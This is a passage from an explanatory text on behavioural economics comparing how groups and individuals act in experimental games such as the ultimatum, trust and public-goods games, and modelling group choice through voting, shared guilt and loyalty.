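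The beauty-contest game tests reasoning about other players. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and a fixed prize goes to whoever is closest to, say, two thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. But if everybody works this out, the best choice is 22, and repeating the argument leads to zero, the only Nash equilibrium. Kugler and colleagues describe experiments in which groups and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, but groups chose lower ones in the next three. Groups evidently learned faster, though they didn't start with a better understanding. They also earned more when they played against individuals.

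### Dividing a sum of money

In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder accepts any positive offer, because a rejection leaves both sides with nothing. A selfish proposer who knows this offers as little as possible. Individuals typically offer 40–50% of the money.

Bornstein and Yaniv, in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, ran two experiments, each with 80 male students. Individuals played against individuals, and groups of three played against groups of three. Group members could discuss their decision face to face, and the sum to be divided was three times as large for groups, so the stake per person was the same. In the second experiment, proposers sealed their offers in envelopes so that the experimenter who delivered them did not know the amounts.

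| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average share the proposer demanded, first experiment | 51.4% | 60.8% |
| Average share the proposer demanded, second experiment | 56.4% | 66.6% |
| Proposers who offered an equal split, both experiments | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Proposers who demanded 70% or more, both experiments | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Offers that the responder rejected, both experiments | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

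Bornstein and Yaniv used the rejections to compare two explanations. If groups were more competitive than individuals, they should have demanded more as proposers and rejected more low offers as responders. If they were more rational, they should have demanded more but accepted lower offers. Groups rejected only one offer, although they received lower offers than individuals did. Three groups offered 20% and all three offers were accepted, while the one individual who offered 20% was turned down. Bornstein and Yaniv conclude that groups were more rational, but 20 offers of each kind are too few to draw firm conclusions about responders, as Charness and Sutter also point out (see *Suggested further reading*).

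Groups profited from their low offers. Group proposers earned about 61% of the money on average and individual proposers about 50%, counting rejected offers as zero. We can't tell from this why individuals offered more. Some may have wanted to be fair, feared a rejection, or not noticed how strong their position was. Two individuals but no groups offered more than half, which Bornstein and Yaniv take as a sign that groups understood the game better.

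The groups' self-interest affected how the two sides divided the money, but did not reduce the total they earned. Both conditions lost one sum in 20 to a rejection. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two selfish sides both earn less than if they had cooperated.

Other bargaining experiments had mixed results. Kugler and colleagues describe one by Robert and Carnevale in which groups also made lower ultimatum offers, and members who later played alone continued to offer less. The group discussion had apparently changed either what they wanted or what they thought a responder would accept. But groups and individuals behaved alike in the power-to-take game, where one side decides how much of the other's money to take, and the other can destroy any part of its money before losing it. Selfish players would take nearly everything and destroy nothing.

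### Giving to someone who cannot refuse

In the dictator game, one side receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to the other, which cannot reject the offer. A selfish dictator gives nothing. The dictator has no reason to fear the other side and the game is very easy to understand, so a difference between groups and individuals should mainly reflect how much they care about the recipient.

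The two main experiments on giving had different results. In 1997, Cason and Mui compared individuals with groups of two. Charness and Sutter report no statistically significant difference in how much they gave, though Kugler and colleagues describe the groups as tending to be more generous. When the two members of a group had different preferences, the more generous one had more influence on the decision. In 2009, Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found that groups of three gave almost 40% less than individuals. People who had been in a group also gave less when they decided alone afterwards.

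Luhan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflicting results. The first is group size, because a member of a larger group can hide more easily and has more partners to support a selfish proposal. The second is that Cason and Mui called each group to the front of the room for feedback and payment, so participants could see who was in it. The groups also talked face to face in Cason and Mui's experiment and by computer in the later experiment.

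Group size is probably the weakest of these explanations, since groups of two behaved like larger groups in McGlynn and Harding's prisoner's dilemma experiment. The others fit better with earlier evidence. In research by Schopler and colleagues, group members defected less when the other side would learn how they had voted, and pairs in Kamei's study contributed more when they could see their partners.

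An experiment with the gift-exchange game also suggests that the way group members talk to each other affects how the group behaves. In this game an employer sets a wage, and a worker then chooses how much effort to make. Effort costs the worker money but earns the employer more, and the employer can't enforce it, so a selfish worker makes the minimum effort and a selfish employer pays the minimum wage. Kocher and Sutter found that groups that used a computer chat paid lower wages than individuals. Groups that talked face to face paid about the same wages as individuals and, as workers, made more effort. Some of the apparent selfishness of groups in this research may therefore come from the anonymity of the laboratory.

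### Passing money to the other side

The centipede game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players take turns. At each turn, a player can either take the larger share of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the pot grow and gives the other player the same choice. The number of turns is limited, so by backward induction a selfish first player should take the money at once.

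McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that when individuals played, the first player took the money at once in only 37 of 662 games. In 23 games, both players passed at every turn.

Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2002), in *Individual and Group Decisions in the Centipede Game*, compared individuals with groups of three. Groups ended the game significantly earlier, although neither groups nor individuals fully followed the prediction. Groups behaved more like *homo economicus*, but ending the game early is not always the best choice for a selfish player. Suppose the pile starts at 5 and doubles with every pass, and whoever takes it gets four fifths and the other side gets the rest. The first player can take 4 now. If they pass, they get 2 if the opponent takes the pile, or can take 16 if the opponent passes too. If the opponent passes with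 probability *p*, passing is worth 2 + 14*p* on average, which is more than 4 when *p* is above one seventh. Against people like those in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, a selfish player with accurate expectations would often do better to pass.

Groups that stop early may be reasoning further back from the end, caring less about the other side, or expecting the other side to stop. Bornstein and colleagues also used a version in which the pile of money stayed the same size, so players couldn't pass in order to increase joint earnings. Groups still ended the game earlier than individuals. Kugler and colleagues report that groups in this version were both less altruistic and less prone to errors in reasoning.

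In the trust game, a sender decides how much of a sum to pass to a receiver. The experimenter usually triples this amount, and the receiver decides how much to send back. A selfish receiver keeps everything, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing, and neither gains from the tripling. Individuals send about half on average. Receivers return about 95% of the amount originally sent, so a typical sender loses slightly by trusting.

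Researchers disagree about which part of the game groups play differently:

- James Cox (2002) found no significant difference in how much groups and individuals sent, but groups returned significantly less.
- Kugler, Bornstein, Kocher and Sutter (2007) found that groups sent significantly less but returned only slightly less. The title of their paper calls groups "just as trustworthy" as individuals.
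- Fei Song (2009) found that groups returned less. As senders, they reported less trust than individuals, but they sent more than individuals who reported the same level of trust.

The amount returned measures selfishness better than the amount sent, because the receiver moves last and doesn't have to worry about what the other player will do. All three experiments suggest that groups return less, but the difference ranges from slight to significant. The amount sent also depends on what the sender expects to get back. In the 2007 experiment, groups expected lower returns than individuals did, so they may have sent less out of distrust. They did not seem to distrust groups in particular, since group receivers were sent about as much as individual receivers.

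Conversable Economist, written by the editor of the journal that published Charness and Sutter's article, points out that when a group keeps its money instead of sending it, both sides earn less than they could have. Better self-interested decisions by each side therefore do not always serve the interests of both.

### Contributing to a common fund

A public goods game is a social dilemma in which several parties decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits all of them equally. Players can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute.

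*The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero, 2022) studied how individuals and teams use such punishment. Its 408 participants at the University of York played as individuals or in teams of three that discussed every decision by chat. Three players, either all individuals or all teams, shared a fund for 24 rounds. Each player received 20 points per round, and every point put into the fund gave each player 0.6 points. A player who contributed a point therefore lost 0.4 points but raised the players' total earnings by 0.8. Each player earned 36 points per round if all contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

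In some sessions there was no punishment. In the others, from the fifth round on, the players voted every four rounds between two systems:

- **Informal punishment.** After seeing the contributions, any player could pay one point to take three points from another player, or 5.5 points in a version with stronger punishment.
- **Formal fines.** Each player paid a fine on every point it kept. The players voted on the rate each round, from 0 to 1.2 points per point kept. The system cost each player 4 points per round, plus a share of the cost of collecting the fines.

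The formal system lets selfish players make themselves cooperate. In the version with weaker punishment, a player who contributes one more point loses 0.4 points, avoids a fine of *r* and saves *r*/5 in collection costs. Contributing therefore increases the player's earnings if 1.2*r* is greater than 0.4, which means *r* must be above one third. The lowest rate on offer that met this condition was 0.4, which was also high enough in the version with stronger punishment. Selfish players who reason clearly should vote for such a rate, because they would then all contribute everything and earn 32 points after the fixed cost, compared with 16 points if the rate were zero and they contributed nothing.

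The table shows average contributions and earnings in rounds 5 to 24.

| Version | Individuals' contribution | Teams' contribution | Individuals' earnings | Teams' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 9.6 | 10.0 | 27.7 | 28.0 |
| Weaker punishment | 11.6 | 16.5 | 23.8 | 29.1 |
| Stronger punishment | 13.8 | 18.8 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Without punishment, teams and individuals contributed about the same, and contributions fell over time. In Kamei's two-player experiment, by contrast, pairs contributed more than individuals. Kamei and Tabero suggest that three players find it harder to cooperate than two. When punishment was possible, teams contributed much more than individuals in both versions. Their advantage in earnings was smaller, because punishment and administration cost points. With the two versions combined, the difference in earnings was just short of significance at the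 5% level.

Teams favoured fines no more than individuals did, and both chose each system about half the time. They differed mainly in the rates they voted for. Under the formal system, individuals voted for a rate of zero 64% of the time when punishment was weaker and 54% when it was stronger, which meant paying the fixed cost without getting any deterrent. Teams did so 34% and 28% of the time, and more than half of their votes were for rates high enough to deter.

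Persuasion within the teams explains this better than majority voting does. Teams chose a zero rate 34% of the time. If each member had the same 64% chance of preferring zero as someone playing alone, at least two of the three would prefer it about 70% of the time. If one member who saw the value of a fine always convinced the others, a team would choose zero only when all three preferred it, or about 26% of the time, which is much closer to the actual rate. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". Gong and colleagues observed the same kind of persuasion in the prisoner's dilemma, where it led groups to defect.

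Teams also used informal punishment somewhat better. Individuals directed more of their punishment than teams did at players who had contributed a lot, which discourages cooperation, but the difference was only borderline significant in a direct comparison.

Teams contributed more than individuals when the rate was too low to deter free riding, which better voting does not explain. A selfish player would have contributed nothing at that rate, but teams contributed 15.1 points on average and individuals 7.5. Kamei and Tabero suggest that teams were more far-sighted and kept contributing for the sake of later rounds. If so, they cooperated because others might respond in kind, like the players who looked ahead in the Ohio experiments.

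### When punished players can strike back

Teams lost this advantage in a later experiment. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), 336 participants at the same university played 15 rounds, with four individuals or four teams of three sharing each fund. In half of the sessions, players could pay one point to deduct three from someone else, and those they punished could then retaliate on the same terms.

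Punishment raised contributions only modestly among both individuals and teams, and neither increase was statistically significant. Most punishment went to low contributors, which should encourage cooperation. But players who punished low contributors suffered about as much retaliation as those who punished high contributors, so enforcing cooperation was risky for everyone.

Two coders read the teams' chats, without relying on what the teams said afterwards, and found that teams punished low contributors largely out of emotion, such as anger, even though partners talked to each other. Emotion was the only motive they identified that reliably predicted retaliation. A selfish player would never retaliate in this game, because it costs money and players received random labels each round, which made it hard to build a reputation.

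The results of the two experiments are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways. The later one had no formal fines or votes, its fund had four players instead of three, and each point in the fund returned only 0.4 points to each player. It also had only 10 sets of teams and 12 sets of individuals in each condition, too few to detect a moderate effect. Retaliation is the most likely reason for the weaker result, since it undermined punishment in earlier experiments with individuals. In the 2022 experiment, the formal system also let teams deter free-riding without exposing an individual punisher to retaliation.

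### When clear reasoning lowers cooperation

Better reasoning can lower or raise cooperation, depending on the game. A selfish player who reasons clearly will see that defecting earns more in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and that a high fine makes everyone better off in Kamei and Tabero's game with fines. Groups that reason better than individuals but are equally selfish would therefore cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma and more in the game with fines. By contrast, a player who cares less about others is less willing to give up money to benefit them, however well the player understands the game.

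Kugler and colleagues describe a study by Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans in which groups and individuals extracted a resource over time, as a fishing fleet does. When a player had the resource to itself, groups were less short-sighted than individuals. When several players shared it, groups competed harder for it than individuals did, and did not use their better planning to protect it for everyone.

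In coordination games, the players' interests largely agree, and the problem is to settle on the outcome that is best for all. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter compared teams and individuals in six such games and found that teams coordinated more efficiently and earned more. A selfish player has no reason to undermine the best outcome once the others are aiming for it, so players who reason clearly also earn more together.

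Groups do not always cooperate more than individuals, however, even when everyone can gain by cooperating. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, had 288 participants at Purdue University play a game modelled on politics, either alone or in pairs. In each round, three players first decided whether to cooperate on a joint project. They then spent some of their earnings on a contest for power, which determined how the next project's benefits would be shared among those who cooperated. After each round there was a seven-in-eight chance of another.

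When all three players have equal power, a player who doesn't cooperate earns 60. A player who cooperates earns 110 if both others do too, 50 if one does and 40 if neither does. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the best reply when both others cooperate. If each of the others cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns an average of 40 + 20*q* + 50*q*², which is more than 60 when *q* is above about 0.46. Players who think the others are less likely than that to cooperate can expect to earn more by not cooperating, though this calculation leaves out the contest and later rounds.

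In one version of the game, only current spending determined a player's power in the next round. Pairs and individuals cooperated about equally often in the first round, but over all rounds pairs cooperated about 14 percentage points less. The gap appeared after the second round. In another version, players who already had power got more from their spending, as incumbent politicians may. Cooperation collapsed among both individuals and pairs in that version, with no significant difference between them.

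Pairs spent less on the contest than individuals did, so a greater desire for power does not explain the gap. Rosokha and colleagues found instead that pairs responded more strongly than individuals to what others had done. Pairs were more likely to keep cooperating after all three players had cooperated, and more likely to stop after both others had defected. Stopping makes sense for a player who expects the others to defect, because cooperating then earns 40 instead of 60, but it also gives the others less reason to start again. Pairs did not earn significantly more than individuals, even though they reacted faster and spent less on the contest.

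## Models of how members' preferences become a group's choice

A group's choice depends on what each member wants and on how the members settle disagreements. Groups could therefore defect more than individuals if their way of settling disagreements favoured defection, even if nobody became less generous or more distrustful by joining a group. Simple models of voting, responsibility and loyalty help show which explanations are possible and what assumptions each requires.

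### Voting

The simplest model assumes that people want the same thing in a group as they would alone. It can be tested on the first round of Kagel and McGee's ten-round games, in which 61.5% of individuals and 41.2% of two-person teams cooperated. Let *c* be the share of people who would cooperate alone. In a random pair, both members want to cooperate with probability *c*², they disagree with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*), and both want to defect with probability (1 − *c*)². With *c* at 0.615, these probabilities are 37.8%, 47.4% and 14.8%. If either member can impose defection, a pair cooperates only when both want to, so 37.8% of pairs should cooperate.

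A group of three that decides by majority cooperates if two or three members want to. If a share *c* of people would cooperate alone, the probability that the group cooperates is *c*³ + 3*c*²(1 − *c*), or about 67% when *c* is 61.5%. The table shows how often groups would cooperate under different rules for the same value of *c*.

| Members | Any member can impose defection | Majority decides | Any member can impose cooperation |
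|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.8% | – | 85.2% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 66.9% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 70.8% | 99.2% |

Majority voting exaggerates whatever most people already prefer. In most of the American experiments by Insko, Schopler and their co-workers, individuals cooperated about 85% of the time. Groups of three that voted by majority should therefore have cooperated about 94% of the time, but they cooperated 49% of the time. Majority voting with unchanged preferences predicts the opposite of the discontinuity effect.

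The rule that lets either member impose defection comes within four percentage points of the observed cooperation rate for pairs, but this does not prove that pairs used it. The experiment had only 52 individuals and 51 teams. If the true share of individuals who cooperate were 55%, the rule would predict 30% cooperation for pairs, and if it were 68%, the rule would predict 46%.

Another process could produce the same rate. Suppose that when two members disagree, each is equally likely to get their way. The pair's cooperation rate then equals the share of members who want to cooperate. If joining a team made people more cautious, so that only 41.2% of them wanted to cooperate, the teams would cooperate 41.2% of the time even though no member had a veto. We cannot tell from the teams' choices alone whether the members' wishes changed or the more cautious member got their way.

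The later supergames make a fixed rule for combining members' preferences look unlikely. If team members want what individual players want, divided pairs must have cooperated about 7% of the time in the first supergame and about 84% of the time in the sixth to produce the observed rates. Either the cooperative members became much more persuasive, or experience changed what team members wanted.

If any member could impose defection, larger groups should cooperate much less than pairs, as the table shows. But in McGlynn and Harding's games against individuals, groups of two behaved like larger ones. This counts against a single member's veto on cooperation as a general description of how groups decide.

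A more direct test is to ask members what they want before they talk. In the research on three-person groups that Wildschut and colleagues describe, a majority for defection nearly always prevailed, but a majority for cooperation prevailed only about half the time. If 61.5% of people favour cooperation and unanimous groups always do what their members want, this pattern gives a group cooperation rate of about 47%, roughly midway between the rates for a veto and for a majority vote.

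In an article on VoxEU, a website where economists present their research, Michal Bauer and colleagues describe experiments on both members' wishes and the group's decision, with 1,679 adolescents in Uganda and 630 in Slovakia. The adolescents made choices alone, stated what they wanted their three-person group to do before any discussion, and then decided together. Groups cooperated less than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side could take away half of the other's payoff to increase its own by a quarter.

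In a second game, the "joy of destruction", each side could give up 10% of its own payoff to destroy half of the other's. A selfish player would never do this, but groups did it more often than individuals. Being in a group made members more willing to harm the other side even before they had discussed anything. Deciding together then slightly increased the share of selfish choices. The pattern was very similar in the two countries. People therefore do not always want the same thing in a group as they would alone, although the voting model assumes that they do.

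### Responsibility

Members may want different things in a group than they would alone because none of them feels fully responsible for what the group does. A common but incomplete argument is that a single vote rarely decides the outcome, so people can vote selfishly with a clear conscience. A short calculation shows why this argument is incomplete.

A member is pivotal if their vote changes the group's choice. In a group of three that decides by majority, this happens when the other two disagree. If each of them votes to defect with probability *d*, the chance of being pivotal is 2*d*(1 − *d*). With *d* at 38.5%, it is 47%. In a group with an odd number of members *n*, the others must split evenly, and the chance is

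π = C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) × [*d*(1 − *d*)]^((*n* − 1)/2),

where C counts the ways of choosing half of the other members. With the same *d*, π falls to 22% in a group of nine and to about 0.5% in a group of 101.

Now suppose that a member gains *G* if the group defects but also suffers a moral cost *M*, such as discomfort at having exploited someone. The vote affects both only when it is pivotal, so voting to defect changes the member's expected satisfaction by

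π*G* − π*M* = π(*G* − *M*).

A smaller π makes the vote matter less, but it never changes which vote is better. Under the 105/75 payoffs, *G* is 70 whatever the other side does, so a member whose moral cost is 80 should vote to cooperate in a group of 3 or 101, just as they would cooperate alone.

Rothenhäusler, Schweizer and Szech (2016), in *Guilt in Voting and Public Good Games*, reach the same conclusion in a more general model, in which people vote on a morally questionable act that benefits all of them. If people feel guilty only when their own vote was pivotal, their willingness to support the act does not depend on the size of the group or the number of votes required. The chance of being pivotal can affect how people vote only if some part of the gain or the moral cost does not depend on that chance in the same way as the rest.

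#### When the private gain or cost is certain

A group member may be certain to gain from a choice while the harm it causes depends on what others choose. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2017) had 124 people in Bonn choose alone between saving a mouse and receiving €10 for having it killed. Another 128 people were in groups of eight. Anyone who chose the money received €10 whatever the others did, but all eight mice died if at least one person chose it. Participants learned only afterwards that the laboratory that supplied the mice would otherwise have killed them.

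When deciding alone, 46.0% of participants chose the money, compared with 58.6% in groups. At least one member of every group chose it, so all the groups' mice died. A member could save the mice only if the other seven all refused the money. If each of them refused with the observed probability of 41.4%, the chance of that was about 0.2%. A member who weighted the harm to the mice by this probability would therefore count only a tiny fraction of it against the full €10.

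Participants' beliefs also mattered. Those who thought they were more likely to be pivotal were less likely to take the money, and of the 17 who expected everyone else to refuse it, only one took it. But about 18% of those who saw no chance of being pivotal still refused. Their refusal did nothing for the mice, and they may have been following a moral rule.

Falk and Szech found a similar difference when people could either keep €10 or have €15 donated to a children's cancer charity. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. After learning what had happened to the donation, more group members chose selfishly in a second round, while people who decided alone hardly changed their choices.

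These results do not apply directly to a team that shares its earnings in a prisoner's dilemma. A member who votes to defect receives the gain only if the team defects, so the gain and the moral burden shrink together. The results apply better to groups whose members can profit individually by harming others.

People can also leave good deeds to others when the cost of helping is certain. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, studied situations in which one helper is enough, such as reporting misconduct at work. Helping costs *k*, and a moral person values the result at *b*, which is more than *k*. A moral person who is alone therefore always helps. In a pair, a moral person gains *b* by waiting if the other person helps, and so prefers to wait if the other's chance of helping is above 1 − *k*/*b*.

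Under the same rule, a group can be more or less likely to help than an individual. Suppose *k* is half of *b*. If 80% of people are moral, a lone person helps 80% of the time. In a pair, moral people sometimes hold back, which lowers each person's overall chance of helping to 50%, so at least one of them helps 75% of the time. If only 40% are moral, a lone person helps 40% of the time. The moral members of a pair then have no reason to hold back, because the other person probably won't help, and at least one of them helps 64% of the time.

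Campos-Mercade tested this with people who could each pay €3 to guarantee another participant €5. He first observed who paid when alone, then formed some pools mostly of people who had paid and others mostly of people who had not. A single person was more likely than a group to ensure the payment in pools made up mostly of payers, and less likely in the other pools. Data from 80 earlier comparisons of helping behaviour fit the same pattern, with groups and individuals about equally likely to help where roughly 80% of people would help alone.

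#### Shared guilt

Members may also feel guilty about an act that goes ahead if they voted for it, even if it would have gone ahead anyway. In the model by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, such guilt gives people a reason to leave it to others to vote for the act. Suppose a member of a group of three expects each of the other two to have an even chance of voting for a profitable but harmful act. If one vote is enough, a member who votes against the act still benefits three quarters of the time. Voting for it raises the chance of benefiting by only a quarter but makes the guilt certain, so a vote for the act is worthwhile only if the guilt is less than a quarter of the gain. If all three votes are necessary, nobody can benefit without voting for the act, so doing so is worthwhile whenever the guilt is less than the gain.

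People may also divide the guilt among everyone who supported the act. Someone who would feel 140 units of guilt for acting alone would refuse to do it for a gain of 70. If three people have to agree and each feels a third of the guilt, that person's share falls to about 47 units, so they vote in favour. Rothenhäusler and colleagues calculate that sharing guilt has roughly the same effect as multiplying the selfish gain by the number of supporters required.

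Both kinds of guilt imply that people will vote for a harmful act more often when it requires more votes. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021), in *Moral transgressions by groups*, tested this prediction and separated the effect of shared guilt from that of wanting to leave the voting to others. Groups of three online workers in the United States could take $1.50 meant for a charity for seriously ill children and split it equally. Depending on the version, this required one, two or three votes.

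In the first version, everyone voted at the same time. In the others, one member of each group stated how they would vote for every possible number of votes in favour from the other two. Feess and colleagues then looked only at the case in which this member's vote would decide whether the group took the money. The member knew their vote would be decisive in that case, so the chance of casting the deciding vote could not explain any difference between the rules.

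| Version | One vote needed | Two votes needed | Three votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes at once | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Pivotal voters | 49% | 63% | 78% |
| Pivotal voters who know how others voted in an earlier session | 51% | 63% | 78% |
| As above, but random votes replace the partners' votes | 50% | 57% | 67% |

The table shows how often people voted to take the money. Among pivotal voters, support rose by 29 percentage points between the rule that required one vote and the rule that required three. The rise was smaller when the computer replaced the partners' votes with random ones, although the difference was only marginally significant. This suggests that part of the effect came from sharing responsibility with people who could have prevented the act. Pivotal voters also took the money more often when their partners favoured it, even though the partners' votes no longer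 counted, so a wish to agree with the group seems to matter too.

Requiring unanimity made individual voters more willing to take money from the charity, but if members voted independently, groups would still take it less often than under the other two rules. At the voting rates in the table's first row, a group of three would take the money 96% of the time when one vote is enough, 82% when two are needed and 49% when all three are.

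In the psychologists' standard prisoner's dilemma procedure, all three members of a group must agree to defect, so they can share the guilt. This could contribute to the discontinuity effect. But an experiment on shared guilt with a charity cannot show how much of the defection between groups comes from sharing guilt and how much from distrust. A charity can't exploit anyone, whereas a group that cooperates with another group risks losing money. Bauer and colleagues report that diffusion of responsibility does not explain why their groups destroyed more of the other side's money.

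#### Satisfaction from the vote itself

If voters get satisfaction from the vote itself, a small chance of being pivotal can make them more moral. Suppose that voting to cooperate gives a member satisfaction *e*, whatever the group ends up doing. The member then votes to defect only if

π(*G* − *M*) > *e*.

With a gain of 70, a moral cost of 40 and an *e* of 5, this requires π to be above one sixth. The member would defect alone and would vote to defect in the groups of three and nine described above. In a group of 101, the same person would vote to cooperate, because the vote is so unlikely to cost them money that they can do what feels right.

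Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2006) argue in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, with support from laboratory experiments, that large elections favour the alternative that voters consider morally better, even if most people would prefer another. A model by Steffen Huck and Kai Konrad, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe, has a similar result. A committee votes on whether to confiscate foreign investments, and each member feels guilty about voting in favour, whatever the outcome. Confiscation becomes less likely as the committee grows.

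This effect runs in the opposite direction to the discontinuity effect, and it did not prevail in Wildschut and Insko's experiment at Southampton, where students who believed they were voting in a group of about ten still defected more than individuals. At their defection rate of 69%, a vote in a group of nine would be pivotal only about 15% of the time, so they could have voted for cooperation with little expected loss. Some may instead have got satisfaction from, for example, showing loyalty to their own side or trying to beat the other. By the same formula, a small chance of being pivotal would encourage them to vote for defection.

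### Loyalty

Loyalty seems to give groups a reason to defect, because a member who cooperates risks their partners' money as well as their own. Whether loyalty is enough to cause defection depends on how the member weighs the payoffs of the people in the other group.

Under the 105/75 payoffs, a lone player who cooperates gives up 70 to add 100 to the opponent's earnings, so they cooperate if the weight *w* they put on those earnings is above 0.7.

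Now let two pairs play, with each member receiving the full payoff, as in the Ohio experiments. If a pair cooperates, each of its members gives up 70 and each of the two opponents gains 100. A member who gives a teammate's earnings the weight *t* wants to cooperate if

200*w* > 70 + 70*t*, or *w* > 0.35(1 + *t*).

A member who doesn't care about the teammate has a *t* of zero, and the threshold for *w* is 0.35. This member is more willing to cooperate than a lone player because the same personal sacrifice benefits two opponents instead of one. If the member cares as much about the teammate as about themselves, *t* is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.7, the same as for a lone player, so even full loyalty only cancels the effect of having a second opponent to benefit.

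If the member instead thinks of the other pair as a single opponent, the benefit to the other side counts as 100*w*, while the cost to the member's own side is still 140 for someone who is fully loyal. The threshold doubles to 1.4, so the member would have to care more about the opponent than about themselves to cooperate. With three people on each side, the threshold is 0.7 if the member counts everyone and 2.1 if they count the other side as one person.

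People may well count in this lopsided way, since they know their partners but often never meet the other side. Falk and Szech also consider it plausible that killing eight mice does not trouble people much more than killing one. But loyalty alone does not explain why groups defect more. Members must also overlook how many people they could help, care less about each opponent than they would as individuals, or care more about their partners than about themselves. The last might be true of leaders accountable to their groups, if they would rather lose their own money than let others down.

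Distrust does not affect this calculation, because cooperating costs 70 whether or not the other side cooperates. Distrust matters if people are willing to cooperate only with opponents who also cooperate. For such a conditional cooperator, *w* might be 0.8 when the other side cooperates and zero when it defects. This person could be fully loyal to their partner and still cooperate with another pair, if they were confident enough that it would cooperate too.

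The experiment by Cooper and Kagel partly tests the model, because the deciders with silent partners had a reason to be loyal but nobody to persuade. They behaved much like individuals, as the model predicts if they cared fully about their partners and counted both opponents. However, the game's length was uncertain, so selfish players could also profit from cooperating. This makes it a weaker test of loyalty than a single round would be.

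Destroying money is harder to explain by loyalty. In the game used by Bauer and colleagues, a side can give up 10% of its payoff to take 50% from the other. If everyone starts with the same amount, a lone player gains satisfaction from this only if *w* is below −0.2, meaning that the player values each unit the opponent loses at more than a fifth of a unit. The threshold is the same for a fully loyal member of a group of three, because destruction costs the partners money too. Groups that destroyed money must have wanted to hurt or outdo the other side, or have made a mistake.

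### Contests in which members choose separately

In the models so far, one choice binds every member of a group. But in many conflicts, people decide for themselves whether to take part, as when workers join a strike or soldiers volunteer to fight. Amnon Rapoport and Gary Bornstein's intergroup prisoner's dilemma models such conflicts. Each member can contribute to their side's effort, which helps their partners but harms the other side.

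For example, two teams might have three members each, with one token per member. A member who keeps the token gets 2. If they contribute it, everyone on their team, including them, gets 1, and everyone on the other team loses 1. Contributing therefore leaves the member 1 worse off than keeping the token, but gives their two teammates a total of 2 and takes 3 from the other team.

A selfish member keeps the token. If everyone is selfish, there is no contest and each person ends up with 2. This changes if each team decides as a unit. The table shows the earnings of each member of team A, then of each member of team B.

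| | B keeps its tokens | B contributes them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its tokens** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A contributes them** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and keeping the tokens is now the cooperative choice towards the other team. Two selfish teams that can bind their members will both contribute and earn nothing, whereas selfish people who choose separately would keep their tokens. Deciding jointly can therefore make groups more competitive, because it removes the temptation to let one's partners contribute instead. In such a contest, cooperation within a team conflicts with cooperation between teams.

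#### Helping one's own side or harming the other

A contribution in this game does not reveal its motive. With the same weights as before, a member contributes if

2*t* > 1 + 3*w*.

Someone indifferent to the other team (*w* = 0) contributes if *t* is above one half. Someone indifferent to their partners contributes if *w* is below minus one third. The same choice can therefore come from wanting to help one's own side or wanting to harm the other. Keeping the token is also ambiguous, because it may reflect selfishness or a reluctance to hurt anyone.

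In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated these motives by adding a second pool. A contribution to it costs the member the same and helps the partners as much, but leaves the other team's earnings unchanged. A loyal member who cares even slightly about the other team should choose this harmless pool, and only someone who wants the other team to lose has a reason to prefer the original, harmful one.

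In experiments with this game, people have contributed mainly out of concern for their own side, and less out of a wish to harm the other. Halevy and co-workers also had two teams of three play it repeatedly, after either a peaceful or a more hostile first phase. The harmless pool significantly reduced conflict between the teams. Much of the conflict in the original game may therefore come from people who want to help their partners and have no other way to do so.

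Hostility has a larger effect when people can express it by withholding help, especially between groups that already dislike each other. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be seen as refusing to give the other side 100 units, so people who would not pay to harm an opponent might still defect. The adolescents in Uganda and Slovakia did sometimes pay to harm the other side, and did so more in groups, but they could not choose to help their partners at the same price instead. The results of the two games are therefore less contradictory than they appear.

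#### Rivalry and cooperation within a group

A contest with another group may also make people more cooperative towards their own partners. *Experimental study of repeated team-games* (1996) compared the intergroup prisoner's dilemma with a dilemma of the same structure inside a single group. People at first contributed more when there was another team to compete with, but contributions fell over the 40 rounds and the difference disappeared. Computer simulations of players who repeat whatever has paid well produced a similar pattern, so the participants may have learned that contributing costs them money.

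The effect of rivalry need not fade, however. In an experiment by Albertazzi, Gil-Gallen and Stringhi, summarised in Decision Lab's *Unity through rivalry*, pairs of people played an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other. Some pairs also competed against another pair in a tournament, although winning earned no extra money. First-round cooperation was 38.7% without a tournament and 54.9% with one, and in the last quarter of the experiment the gap exceeded 21 percentage points. Fewer people in the tournament always defected, and more used cooperative strategies such as grim trigger.

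One likely reason the effect lasted is that players had selfish reasons to keep cooperating once they had started. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, contributing costs a member money in every round. The rivalry in the tournament may have given partners a shared goal that helped them start cooperating, and their future earnings then gave them a reason to continue. The experiment measured cooperation only between the two members of a pair, not how pairs would have treated their rivals if they had been able to help or harm them.

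#### Local and global cooperation

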